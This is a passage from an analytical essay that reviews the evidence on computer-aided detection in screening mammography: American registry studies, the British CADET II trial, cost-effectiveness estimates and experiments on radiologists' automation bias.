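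Matthew Gromet, a radiologist in Charlotte, North Carolina, published a rebuttal in 2008 based on much more experienced readers. *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* (Yee, 2008) reports the results. Nine radiologists at Gromet's practice had double-read mammograms until 2003, when they switched to a single reader with CAD. They had read an average of 13,201 mammograms each with CAD.

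| Charlotte, 2001 to 2005 | Recall rate | Sensitivity | Cancers found per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 10.2% | 81.4% | 4.12 |
| Two readers | 11.9% | 88.0% | 4.46 |
| One reader with CAD | 10.6% | 90.4% | 4.20 |

The nine-point gain in sensitivity over the first reader, with hardly any extra recalls, is weaker evidence against Fenton than it appears, because the comparison is unfair to the first reader. When two people read a mammogram, every cancer that only the second one catches counts as a miss for the first. No second person checked the reader who used CAD, so some of her misses could have gone unnoticed until the next screen. If the second reader's extra finds had all gone unnoticed too, the first reader's measured sensitivity would have been about 87% instead of 81.4%. The real gain from CAD could therefore be anywhere from about three points to nine, before allowing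 for chance or for changes between the two periods. Gromet's results still suggest that experienced radiologists can use CAD without recalling many more women.

Andy Smith of Hologic, which by then owned the maker of ImageChecker, asked why Fenton's team had made so little of a drop in interval cancers. Cancers that the radiologists missed did fall at the seven facilities, from about 1.0 to 0.8 per 1,000 mammograms. This was the outcome that most needed to improve, but the radiologists missed 25 cancers where the old rate would have given 32, and a difference of seven is well within chance. Smith also said that virtually none of the study's conclusions were statistically significant, but its findings on recalls and biopsies were.

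Several critics suspected that radiologists had misused the software. Carl D'Orsi, a co-author of the study, was also vice chair of the American College of Radiology's breast imaging commission and a shareholder in R2, which had developed ImageChecker. He told Diagnostic Imaging of reports that some radiologists looked at the marks before reading the mammogram. Fenton said his study's advantage was that it showed how radiologists in the community actually used CAD. He was right for deciding whether clinics should buy the software. The objection still matters for deciding whether better training would fix the problem, because the registry has no record of how radiologists used the marks.

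### The larger study of 2011

Fenton's team got more data from the consortium and also looked at the size and stage of the cancers. *Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice*, published in 2011, covered more than 1.6 million film mammograms of 684,956 women in seven states from 1998 to 2006. Of the 90 facilities, 25 adopted CAD, and they used it for an average of 27.5 months.

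The 2011 study was not a fully independent check on the 2007 study. It covered the same three states plus four more, and all of the same years, so it probably includes most of the earlier data.

CAD still produced extra false alarms, but far fewer than in the 2007 study. The odds ratio for specificity was 0.87 (0.85 to 0.89), compared with 0.68 in 2007. According to AuntMinnie, the false-positive rate typically went from 8% to 9%, so CAD caused about ten extra false alarms per 1,000 women instead of thirty. More facilities and more practice may explain the improvement. Another possible reason is that Fenton's team adjusted for the period of the examination this time, while the main 2007 analysis did not list calendar year among its adjustments. If recalls were rising everywhere, part of that rise would have appeared as an effect of CAD in the 2007 results.

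The odds ratio for sensitivity was 1.06 (0.84 to 1.33). If radiologists find 80% of cancers without CAD, this corresponds to about 81% with it, with an interval of 77% to 84%. The odds ratio was 0.96 for invasive cancers and 1.55 for DCIS, but neither result was statistically significant.

Before adjustment, cancers found per 1,000 women fell from 3.6 before CAD to 3.2 afterwards, and invasive cancers fell from 2.8 to 2.3. After Fenton's team adjusted for the women's ages, their use of hormone therapy, the period and other factors, the odds ratio for detection was 1.01, as MDedge's *CAD Software Does Not Improve Mammogram Accuracy* (2011) reports. So the fall probably had little to do with CAD, and a simple before-and-after comparison can be misleading even with more than a million mammograms.

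The sensitivity results alone can't refute Levman's objection, because the 1.8-point rise in his example is within Fenton's confidence interval. Tumour size and stage, which Nishikawa had recommended looking at, should be more informative. Fenton's team found no improvement in either. The odds that an invasive cancer was stage I were 0.97 times as high with CAD as without it, and the odds that it measured 15 millimetres or less were 0.92 times as high. Neither difference was statistically significant.

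This is a good reply, but it does not rule out a small benefit. Before CAD, 58% of the invasive tumours were already small, so earlier diagnosis could increase that share only by catching some of the other 42% while they were still small. If CAD brought forward the diagnosis of one cancer in ten by a year, the share of small tumours could rise by four points at most. A rise of one or two points would be easy to miss.

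In 2013 another study by Fenton's team, using Medicare records of 163,099 women aged 67 to 89, did find a shift towards earlier stages. According to AuntMinnie, women screened at sites with CAD were about as likely to have invasive cancer as other women, but had slightly higher odds of stage I cancer (odds ratio 1.06) and lower odds of stages II to IV (0.92). Earlier detection should produce this pattern, which is probably the best evidence for CAD in any of the large American studies, but the differences are small and could reflect other features of the sites that bought the software. Women screened at CAD sites also had more DCIS (1.17) and more follow-up mammography (1.28), and Fenton doubted that treating DCIS would help a woman of 80.

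Critics of the 2011 study again pointed to the age of the data and to the use of film, which can add noise when it is scanned for the software. Michael Linver, who had also disputed the Pittsburgh results, found it hard to believe that current CAD would not benefit the average radiologist, according to Yee's *Breast CAD specialists respond to JNCI study*. Wendie Berg of the University of Pittsburgh took the results as a "warning bell" that radiologists might be growing complacent about subtle masses, which the software was known to mark less reliably than calcifications.

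Donald Berry, a statistician who wrote the journal's editorial, agreed that the software might get better, but he wanted it improved in experiments, not while millions of women were exposed to something that might do more harm than good. His advice came about a decade too late, because clinics had already bought CAD widely.

### Digital mammograms, 2003 to 2009

Lehman and colleagues (2015) answered the complaints that earlier studies had relied on film and on radiologists inexperienced with CAD. They used only digital mammograms, of which 495,818 were read with CAD and 129,807 without it, from 66 facilities.

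| | With CAD | Without CAD | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% | 0.81 (0.60 to 1.10) |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% | 1.02 (0.94 to 1.11) |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 4.06 | 4.10 | 0.99 (0.84 to 1.15) |
| Invasive cancers found | 2.91 | 3.05 | 0.92 (0.77 to 1.08) |
| DCIS found | 1.19 | 0.95 | 1.39 (1.03 to 1.87) |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 1.14 (0.87 to 1.50) |

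The extra false alarms had disappeared, as radiologists recalled 8.7% of women when they used CAD and 9.1% when they did not. Perhaps newer software made fewer false marks, or radiologists had learned to disregard them. The results stayed the same when Lehman and colleagues left out each radiologist's first year with CAD, which is a much stronger test of the learning-period objection than Fenton's exclusion of three months.

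Nishikawa's objection to comparing detection rates does not apply to interval cancers. If CAD helps radiologists find more cancers, the interval cancer rate should stay lower for as long as the clinic uses the software. Interval cancers were slightly more common with CAD, and the confidence interval rules out a fall of more than about 13%. In the earlier example, where CAD raised sensitivity from 80% to 90%, they fell by half. Unless the comparison is badly biased, CAD did not raise sensitivity by nearly that much in these clinics.

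The comparison could be biased because the two groups of women were different. Of the women whose mammograms radiologists read with CAD, 83% were white and 7% were Asian or Pacific Islander, compared with 49% and 34% of those whose mammograms were read without it. More women in the CAD group had also had a mammogram the year before (73% against 57.5%). Frequent screening finds the easy cancers earlier, so those left to find at the next screening are harder to detect. In Fenton's 2007 data, radiologists found 77% of cancers in women screened 9 to 15 months earlier and 88% in women screened 21 to 27 months earlier. The difference in recent screening alone could lower sensitivity in the CAD group by up to 1.7 points, nearly the whole gap in sensitivity between the groups.

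Lehman and colleagues adjusted for race and for the time since the last mammogram, and the odds ratio for sensitivity was still 0.81, so screening frequency probably doesn't explain the difference. They had less complete data on breast density, which was missing for 40% of the mammograms read without CAD and 14% of those read with it.

DCIS was the only kind of cancer that radiologists found more often with CAD, yet their measured sensitivity for it was no higher (93.2% with CAD, 94.3% without). DCIS rarely causes a lump, so if a radiologist overlooks it, the woman will hardly ever be diagnosed within the year, and the case won't be counted as missed. The registries counted only nine missed cases among the 129,807 mammograms without CAD. Measured sensitivity for DCIS will therefore be high however much of it radiologists overlook, and Levman's objection is entirely right here. Only the number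 of cases found can show whether CAD helps radiologists find more DCIS, though finding more doesn't establish that the women are better off.

### Comparing a radiologist with herself

Some radiologists are much better than others, and this can distort a comparison of mammograms read with and without CAD. Suppose radiologist A finds 90% of cancers and mostly works without CAD, while radiologist B finds 80% and mostly works with it. Even if the software makes no difference to either, CAD will appear to lower the detection rate.

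| | Cancers without CAD | Found | Cancers with CAD | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist A | 100 | 90 | 20 | 18 |
| Radiologist B | 20 | 16 | 100 | 80 |
| Both | 120 | 106 (88%) | 120 | 98 (82%) |

The totals make CAD look harmful, although it did nothing. Comparing A with herself and B with herself gives the right answer.

Lehman and colleagues compared readings with and without CAD among the 107 radiologists who had done both. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without it. The odds of finding a cancer were about half as high with CAD (odds ratio 0.53, confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97), while specificity was practically the same.

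This result, if right, is the most worrying in the three studies, because the FDA had assumed that CAD could not cause missed cancers when radiologists used it correctly. Lehman and colleagues concluded in their abstract that CAD "may result in missed cancers".

They also urged caution because this was a subgroup analysis. The radiologists would have missed about 24 of the roughly 230 cancers in the mammograms they read without CAD. At their sensitivity with CAD, they would have missed about 38, a difference of 14 cancers across 107 radiologists. The confidence interval is therefore wide. It runs from a fall of 18 percentage points to a fall of less than half a point, starting from a sensitivity of 89.6% without CAD.

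Comparing the same radiologist's results with and without CAD removes differences in skill between radiologists, but not differences between the sites where she worked or changes over time. A radiologist who acquired CAD partway through the study used it in later years, when she was older and perhaps busier. Lehman and colleagues acknowledged that some clinics might have used CAD mainly for difficult mammograms, which would make it look worse than it was.

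Results from radiologists who always or never used CAD are another reason for doubt. A rough calculation from the overall figures, assuming that cancer was equally common in every group, puts sensitivity at around 89% for those who always used CAD and around 86% for those who never did. This suggests that CAD looked slightly helpful in that comparison but harmful among radiologists who read mammograms both with and without it. Differences in skill could explain the apparent benefit, and chance could explain a good part of both results.

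### Benefit and harm across the three studies

The adjusted odds ratios follow a pattern.

| | 2007 | 2011 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.68 | 0.87 | 1.02 |
| Sensitivity | 1.46 | 1.06 | 0.81 |
| The two multiplied | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The apparent gain in sensitivity shrank from one study to the next, as did the increase in false alarms. A test that is better at separating cancers from healthy breasts should raise the product above 1, whatever the radiologist's threshold for recall, but none of the three products is above 1. The sensitivity figures are imprecise enough that the true products could be above 1, but the simplest reading is that CAD sometimes changed how many women radiologists recalled without making them better at choosing which women to recall.

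The studies make a large benefit unlikely. The upper ends of the intervals for invasive cancer correspond to gains in sensitivity of about three percentage points in the 2011 study and two in the 2015 study. With fewer than four invasive cancers per 1,000 women, that is at most about one extra invasive cancer caught for every 10,000 women screened. This limit applies to cancers that would otherwise have been diagnosed within the year. CAD may also have found some slower-growing cancers one screen early, as Levman argued. The Medicare study gives this some support, but the benefit to those women would usually be smaller.

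There is good evidence that clinics using CAD on film recalled more healthy women, probably closer to ten extra per 1,000 than thirty. There was no sign of this with digital mammograms. The evidence that CAD made radiologists miss cancers comes mostly from the 107 radiologists. It is too weak to show that this happened, but it is a reason to run experiments in which researchers control which cancers the software marks.

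The increase in DCIS appears in some form in all three studies and in the Medicare records, so it is probably real. It could be a benefit or a harm, depending on how many of the lesions would have become dangerous. Registry data on detection can't settle which it is, but data on deaths could in principle. In a 2007 editorial, Hall called for larger controlled studies that would count deaths, though he expected the results to be "controversial, indeterminate, or quickly passé" because new technology would arrive before the researchers had finished.

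## The British trial that replaced a second reader with software (CADET II)

The American registry studies compared radiologists who used CAD with radiologists who worked alone. In Britain two people already read each mammogram, and the screening programme was short of readers just as it planned to invite more women. The programme wanted to know whether one reader with CAD could do the work of two.

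*Single Reading with Computer-Aided Detection for Screening Mammography* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008) reported the results of the second Computer-Aided Detection Evaluation Trial (CADET II), which tested replacing the second reader with software. The trial included 31,057 women in Manchester, Coventry and Nottingham. Two readers found 199 cancers, and one reader with CAD found 198. Cancer Research UK, the charity that funded the trial, said in *Mammograms read by computers will boost cancer detection and reduce doctors’ workload* (2008) that a computer could "safely replace a medical expert".

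### Reading the same films both ways

In an earlier study, CADET I, readers using CAD reread more than 10,000 mammograms that pairs of readers had judged in 1996. They found slightly more cancers than the pairs had and recalled more women (Gillan and Gilbert, 2009, *CAD Et Depistage Du Cancer Du Sein*). But 2.3% of those mammograms were from women with cancer, about three times the share in ordinary screening, and no woman's care depended on the new readings.

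CADET II took place during real screening, from September 2006 to August 2007. The researchers randomly assigned 1,152 women to double reading, 1,182 to a single reader with CAD, and 28,723 to both. Almost all the trial's findings come from 28,204 women in this last group.

Aberdeen Royal Infirmary's *Computer-Aided Breast Cancer Detection in Women Undergoing Screening Mammography*, a copy of the trial's public registration, describes how the films were read. In double reading, a third reader settled disagreements, as was usual in Britain. The reader with CAD looked at the films once before seeing the software's marks. If she disagreed with the marks, she could ask a colleague for a second opinion, so "single reading" may sometimes have involved more than one person.

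In this matched-pair design, the same women's films went through both procedures, so the researchers could sort every cancer by which procedure had found it.

| | One reader with CAD found it | One reader with CAD missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers found it | 170 | 29 |
| Two readers missed it | 28 | unknown |

Both procedures found 170 of the cancers, so the comparison depends on the 57 that only one of them found. Chance could easily shift the difference between the two totals by about 15 cancers either way, compared with about 39 if the trial had used two separate groups of 28,204 women.

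The results from the two small groups show that comparing separate groups can mislead. Double reading found 12 cancers in one group (10.4 per 1,000 women) and readers using CAD found eight in the other (6.8 per 1,000), a difference that looks worrying but is well within chance. Gillan and Gilbert write that the small groups were meant to reduce reader bias, presumably because readers then couldn't count on a colleague seeing the same films. This safeguard was weak because about 96% of the films that the CAD readers saw also went to a pair of readers, so anyone who knew the design could be fairly confident that others would check the same films.

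### One cancer fewer and 150 more recalls

| | Two readers | One reader with CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, out of 227 | 199 | 198 |
| Sensitivity | 87.7% | 87.2% |
| Specificity | 97.4% | 96.9% |
| Recall rate | 3.4% | 3.9% |
| Positive predictive value | 21.1% | 18.0% |

The reader with CAD recalled about 150 more women than the pair did, or five more per 1,000, and found one cancer fewer. Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2012), in *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, give the confidence interval for the difference in recall rates as 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points, so chance is a poor explanation. (They also describe the difference in specificity as not statistically significant, which is hard to believe. The two procedures found practically the same number of cancers, so nearly all of the extra recalls must have been healthy women.)

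CADET II was an equivalence trial. In an ordinary trial, failing to find a difference may only mean that the trial was too small. To show equivalence, researchers must set the largest difference they would accept, then check that the confidence interval excludes anything larger. The trial's P value of 0.89 for cancer detection is therefore weak evidence of equivalence.

The confidence interval for the difference in sensitivity runs from 7.4 percentage points worse with CAD to 6.6 points better. At the lower limit, one reader with CAD would find 17 fewer cancers than two readers among these 28,204 women, or about 1,000 fewer a year in a programme that screens 1.7 million women annually. The best estimate is that the two methods were almost identical, but the interval is too wide to support the statement by Stephen Duffy, a co-author, that "we can now say for certain" that CAD was as good as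 standard practice.

### Helping a reader and replacing one

Cancer Research UK also said in its announcement that in the United States, where one person reads each mammogram, readers using CAD "will be even more effective". The abstract of the trial's paper, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), said only that CAD "could improve" detection there.

It is reasonable to infer that CAD helps a lone reader, because one reader with CAD finds as many cancers as two readers, and two readers find more than one. CADET II tested only the first of these premises, since none of its three groups had one reader working without software.

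For the other half, Gilbert and colleagues relied on earlier studies, in which a second reader raised detection by 4% to 14%. A meta-analysis found a 10% increase. The table applies these figures to the 199 cancers that the pairs found.

| If a second reader adds | One reader alone would find | Extra cancers found because of CAD |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 175 | 23 |
| 10% | 181 | 17 |
| 4% | 191 | 7 |
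| nothing | 199 | −1 |

Every row is consistent with the trial's result of 198 against 199. CAD helps a great deal in the top row but not at all in the bottom row, where it can replace the second reader only because the second reader doesn't help either.

The bottom row is unlikely. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, a Dutch study of 99,013 mammograms, the first reader found 616 cancers and the second added 82, or 13%. The European Commission's review implies about 8%. The trial is therefore decent indirect evidence that CAD helped these readers. But at the low end of the confidence interval, a reader with CAD would have found only 182 cancers, as many as a lone reader would find if a second reader adds 9%. The possibility that CAD did nothing is therefore either at the edge of the confidence interval or inside it, depending on which estimate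 of the second reader's contribution is right.

If a second reader adds 10%, CAD raised sensitivity by about seven percentage points in Britain. The later American registry studies were consistent with a gain of at most two or three points for invasive cancer. Chance could explain some of the difference, but the readers were also very different. Every reader in CADET II had at least six years' experience and read more than 5,000 cases a year, over ten times the American minimum. They also had four days of training with the software, including two days of practice on old films.

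The British readers also recalled far fewer women than American readers did, which may have given the software's correct marks more chances to change the outcome, as perhaps happened in Freer and Ulissey's study. This explanation is only a guess, but if it is right, CAD could be useful in Manchester and nearly useless in an average American clinic. NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, called the trial's implications for American practice "unclear" because Britain used double reading and readers who were not physicians.

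In *Single reading with computer-aided detection performed by selected radiologists*, Bargalló, Santamaría and colleagues (2014) later reported that a Spanish programme found more cancers, and recalled more women, when experienced radiologists read alone with CAD. But they concluded that CAD did not help these radiologists detect more cancers. If that's right, the programme found more cancers because of the radiologists it chose, though an administrator who looked only at its results could easily have credited the software.

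### The cancers that nobody found

The sensitivities of about 87% are too high because they leave out the cancers in the "unknown" cell of the first table. Gilbert and colleagues acknowledged this in a passage quoted in *NEJM study finds single reading with mammo CAD matches double reading* (Yee, 2008). They did not yet have complete data on interval cancers, but pointed out that both procedures had missed the same ones, so the comparison between them would hold.

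They were right about the comparison. If both methods had missed another 100 cancers, their sensitivities would have been 60.9% and 60.6%, still one cancer apart. But the 87% is not comparable with the 85% that Lehman and colleagues found for American radiologists with CAD, because the American figure includes interval cancers and the British one does not.

The first table gives a rough minimum for the number of cancers that both procedures missed. If the procedures missed cancers independently, that number would be about 29 × 28 / 170, or five. The real number is almost certainly larger, because a cancer that is faint or hidden by dense tissue is hard for everyone to see.

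*Mammographic features of breast cancers at single reading with computer-aided detection* (2010) compares the kinds of cancer that each procedure found in the trial. ImageChecker, the only product tested, marked every cancer that appeared as microcalcifications and 87% of the masses, but only half of the parenchymal deformities, which are areas where the structure of the breast tissue looks distorted. The pairs of readers recalled more of the deformities, which is consistent with the software's weakness there, though deformities made up only 6% of the cancers, or about 14 women. Surprisingly, the reader with CAD had no advantage on microcalcifications even though the software marked all of them, apparently because two experienced readers hardly needed help finding them.

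### Why Britain kept its second reader

Guerriero, Gillan and colleagues (2011), in *Is computer aided detection (CAD) cost effective in screening mammography?*, used the trial's results to estimate what replacing the second reader with software would cost the National Health Service. These are their figures for a large screening unit.

| Per 1,000 women screened | Change in cost with CAD |
|---|---|
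| Reading time | −£1,176 |
| Examining the extra women recalled | +£764 |
| Equipment and upgrades | +£475 |
| Maintenance | +£144 |
| Training | +£20 |
| Total | +£227 |

In small units, the extra cost was £590. The five extra recalls per 1,000 women, at about £153 each, used up nearly two thirds of the money saved on reading.

The cost estimate is sensitive to its inputs. If the true difference in recall was 0.3 points, the lower end of its confidence interval, CAD would save a large unit £76 per 1,000 women. If all the readers were radiologists, it would save £320, but if they were all breast clinicians or specially trained radiographers, who are paid less, it would cost an extra £849. Britain was already training radiographers to read mammograms, which weakened the financial case for CAD. The estimate also assumes that readers take no longer with CAD than without it. Ten extra seconds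 per woman would add about £200 per 1,000 women.

Fiona Gilbert told AuntMinnie that arbitration should be used with CAD to keep recalls down. But the software makes so many false marks that, as Guerriero and colleagues noted, sending every disagreement to another person would amount to double reading plus CAD and would not be cost-effective.

The following year, Azavedo and colleagues published a systematic review for a Swedish government agency that evaluates medical methods. They looked for studies of at least 5,000 women in population screening that compared one radiologist using CAD with two radiologists. From 1,049 abstracts, they selected four studies and judged three of them to be of low quality. One of the three was Gromet's study from Charlotte. In another of the three, which covered 6,111 British women, one reader with CAD found 91.5% of the cancers and two readers found 98.4%,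 a difference that was not statistically significant.

The reviewers rated the remaining study, CADET II, as moderate in quality. They found the evidence "insufficient" to say whether one reader with CAD was at least as accurate as two. They objected to the incomplete follow-up, the use of scanned film when clinics were going digital, and the readers' unusual experience, and noted that none of the studies had compared survival.

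This is a demanding standard, and "insufficient" does not mean that CAD was worse. But a screening programme with a working system would have taken a risk for no clear saving by switching to single reading with CAD. The British programme had not made the switch by 2011, and double reading with arbitration was still the European standard in 2023, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*.

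Researchers have again compared newer AI systems with double reading. When companies began offering these systems, British officials asked for evidence that was missing from CADET II. The *Interim guidance on incorporating artificial intelligence into the NHS Breast Screening Programme*, published in May 2021, calls for data on interval cancers and on the types of cancer the software finds, including those that might never have caused harm.

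## How marks changed radiologists' decisions

CADET II and the American registry studies counted the cancers that readers found with CAD, but could not show how a mark, or the lack of one, changed a reader's decision on a particular mammogram. Laboratory experiments can, because the researchers know where each cancer is and whether the software marked it. They help explain how radiologists could use software that marks most cancers without finding more cancers than before.

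### Why sensitive software can add nothing

Divide the cancers into those the software marks and those it leaves unmarked. Let *m* be the share it marks, *a* the share of marked cancers that the radiologist recalls, and *b* the share of unmarked cancers that she recalls. The sensitivity of the radiologist and the software together is

*m* × *a* + (1 − *m*) × *b*

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, gave an equivalent formula for the chance that the pair misses a cancer. The software's standalone sensitivity, which companies advertised, is *m*. If the radiologist ignored the marks, the pair's sensitivity would equal her unaided sensitivity, however high *m* was.

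Here is an invented example with 100 cancers, of which the software marks 80.

| | Found without seeing the marks | Found after seeing the marks |
|---|---|---|
| 80 marked cancers | 88%, or 70.4 | 90%, or 72 |
| 20 unmarked cancers | 60%, or 12 | 50%, or 10 |
| All 100 cancers | 82.4 | 82.0 |

The marks help radiologists find slightly more of the cancers that the software marks. But radiologists find fewer of the cancers it leaves unmarked, perhaps because they trust it to have marked anything important, and overall they do slightly worse.

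CAD raises sensitivity only if *m* times the rise in *a* is greater than (1 − *m*) times the fall in *b*. When *m* is 0.8, each point lost on unmarked cancers affects sensitivity a quarter as much as a point gained on marked ones. In the example, *a* would have to rise by 2.5 points to offset the 10-point fall in *b*, but it rises by only 2. With these changes in *a* and *b*, the software would have to mark more than 10/12 of the cancers, or 83%, to raise sensitivity.

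Software is also less useful if it marks mainly the cancers that radiologists find anyway. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues checked this in *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography* (2005), using data from a British experiment by Paul Taylor. Fifty readers judged 180 mammograms, 60 of them with cancer, once with ImageChecker and once without it. Without it, the readers missed 24.7% of the cancers. The software failed to mark 25%. If these failures were unrelated, reader and software would both have missed the same cancer about 6% of the time, but they did so 14.3% of the time, so the cancers that were hard for people tended to be hard for the software too.

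The readers missed a cancer 741 times without CAD, and the software correctly marked the cancer in 314 of those cases. If they had acted on every correct mark and changed nothing else, their sensitivity would have risen by 10.5 percentage points, but it rose by about 0.6.

The same reader often judged the same mammogram differently on the two occasions.

| | Missed without CAD, found with it | Found without CAD, missed with it |
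|---|---|---|
| Marked cancers | 147 | 113 |
| Unmarked cancers | 73 | 89 |

A correct mark is unlikely to make a reader miss a cancer, so most of the 113 reversals probably came from readers' ordinary inconsistency. Inconsistency should produce about as many reversals in the other direction, which leaves roughly 34 finds to credit to the marks, or one in nine of the 314 marked cancers that readers had missed. Allowing only for chance, the true share in Taylor's experiment could be anywhere from almost nothing to about a fifth. Even a fifth is far below the 72% of correct marks that CADx had assumed radiologists would act on.

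### Cancers the software left unmarked

Taylor's readers found slightly fewer of the unmarked cancers when they used CAD, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Other experiments found larger drops.

Stephen Taplin of the Group Health Cooperative in Seattle and his colleagues published a study in December 2006. According to Patient Care Online's *For Mammogram's Meaning, Radiologists Reign Over Computer*, 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms in two sessions six months apart, once with CAD and once without. Two thirds of the women developed cancer within two years.

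Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, studied how readers respond when the software fails. They chose 60 mammograms, 30 with cancer, so that ImageChecker had failed to mark 20 of the 30 cancers. Twenty readers from Taylor's experiment judged the set with CAD and found only 52% of the cancers. This result was so low that the researchers checked whether the cancers were difficult to find by giving the same films to 19 other readers without CAD, who found 68%.

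The table also includes the Florence experiment with 19 radiologists and 120 mammograms, reported in *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*. The figures for Florence and for Taylor's readers are calculated from published counts.

| | Marked cancers found, without and with CAD | Unmarked cancers found, without and with CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor's readers | 86%, 88% | 43%, 41% |
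| Taplin's readers | 82.7%, 83.1% | 37.4%, 30.1% |
| Florence | 40%, at most 60% | 25%, 10% |
| Alberdi and colleagues (2004) | 90%, 81% | 57%, 39% |

Taplin's rates are for cancers diagnosed within a year. They rose 0.4 points for marked cancers and fell 7.3 points for unmarked ones, so the software would have to mark about 95% of cancers for the gain to offset the loss. The rates seem to cover only visible masses, so they cannot be combined to give the overall sensitivity, which fell from 63.2% to 62%. The radiologists also became slightly better at clearing healthy women. Taplin thought they might be deferring to the software, and said "it is hard to ignore the technology".

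The Florence researchers reported that sensitivity rose from 32.2% to 42.1% with CAD. This looks better than the figures in the table because they assumed that CAD could only add recalls. If a radiologist recalled a woman in the first session, without CAD, but not in the second, with it, the researchers still counted her as recalled. For cancers that CAD did not mark, radiologists suspected cancer in 77 of 304 readings without CAD and in only 31 with it. Counting their actual decisions with CAD gives a sensitivity of at most 34%, which removes nearly all of the ten-point gain. The published rise in recalls among healthy women rests on the same assumption and is probably too high as well.

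The 2004 experiment by Alberdi and colleagues has a different problem. It compared two separate groups of readers, one with CAD and one without. The researchers did not assign readers to the groups at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. The readers with CAD also found fewer of the correctly marked cancers and recalled fewer healthy women, so they may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. That reluctance could explain about half of the 18-point gap on unmarked cancers.

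The gap was largest on mammograms where the software had marked nothing. Readers found 46% of the cancers on these mammograms without CAD and 21% with it. Experienced readers later judged that six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible. Without those six, the figures were 54% and 33%, but they are based on only five cancers.

Some readers did not realize how badly the software was performing. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same share of cancers as in Taylor's experiment. Five found the marks more useful than before because fewer were distracting.

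### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when it is wrong, including when the machine fails to flag something. Psychologists had already studied it in simulated aviation tasks, where people with an automated aid failed to respond to events the aid had missed. Alberdi and colleagues thought they were the first to report it in radiology.

They suggested two ways a missing mark could mislead a reader. She might search less thoroughly and never notice the cancer. Or she might notice something doubtful, see that the software has not marked it, and decide it is harmless. In the second case she is using CAD to judge a lesion, although its makers designed it only to help her find one.

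It is reasonable to find a blank printout reassuring. Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008), in *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, analysed marks from the British rereading of mammograms taken in 1996. The software made no marks on 36% of healthy women's mammograms. It marked the cancer in 94% of the women whose cancers the original readers had found, so at most 6% of those women's mammograms were blank. For cancers of this kind, a blank printout cuts the odds of cancer by a factor of six. A printout with marks raises the odds by only about half, because most healthy women's mammograms have marks too.

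But these are mostly cancers that readers can find for themselves. When Gilbert and colleagues included cancers diagnosed in later years, 35% of the women with cancer had blank printouts, almost the same proportion as among healthy women. Many of those cancers would have been absent in 1996 or too faint for anyone to see. Still, when a cancer is faint and just visible, a blank printout is probably much less reassuring than it seems.

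The readers in this study recalled 29 of the 193 women whose cancers the software had not marked. Gilbert and colleagues concluded from this that the missing marks had not misled the readers. The recalls show that the readers did not follow the software blindly, but it may still have influenced them. The same readers did not judge the films without CAD, and if they had, they might have recalled more of these women, for example 40.

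Relying on the absence of marks also reduces false alarms. When Taylor's readers looked at healthy women's mammograms that had no marks, their false alarm rate was six percentage points lower with CAD than without it. A screening programme might accept a few more missed cancers in exchange for far fewer false alarms. But the makers sold CAD to find more cancers, and they promised on its label that correct use would not cause any misses.

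### Did CAD hinder the best readers?

Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, suspected that Taylor's experiment had found no average effect because CAD helped some readers and hindered others. They measured each reader's skill without CAD as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so a reader who recalls women at random scores 0 and one who makes no mistakes scores 1. They measured each cancer's difficulty by the share of readers who missed it without CAD. They then used logistic regression, which fits curves to yes-or-no outcomes, to estimate how the marks changed the chance that a reader of a given skill would recall a cancer of a given difficulty.

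The cutoffs for dividing the readers and the cancers came from the fitted curves. Among the 44 readers who scored below 0.65, CAD raised sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). Among the six best readers, it lowered sensitivity on the 15 hardest cancers by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7). The software had marked 82% of the easier cancers but only 27% of the hardest.

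The loss among the best readers is more surprising, but it amounts to only about 13 decisions. Without CAD, the six recalled the hardest cancers in 36 of 89 readings, or 40.4%. They counted as the best partly because of these readings, so some had probably been lucky and would have done worse the next time with or without the marks. Povyakalo and colleagues considered this and thought it had little influence. However, the other 44 readers found 29.3% of the hardest cancers without CAD, so if the six were really no better at finding these cancers, luck alone could account for 11 of the 14.5 percentage points they lost.

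There is little other evidence that CAD mainly helps weaker readers. *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system* compared seven breast specialists with 13 radiologists in training. With CAD, sensitivity rose by 3.2 percentage points among the specialists and 2.6 among the trainees. In Florence, how much a radiologist improved with CAD was unrelated to how well she read without it.

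### Deliberately wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography*, published by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues in 2023, reported a more direct test. The researchers gave 27 radiologists a purported AI system that suggested a BI-RADS category for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were deliberately wrong.

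| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the system was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists did much better than the others, but even they gave the correct category less than half the time. The inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggested category that was too high.

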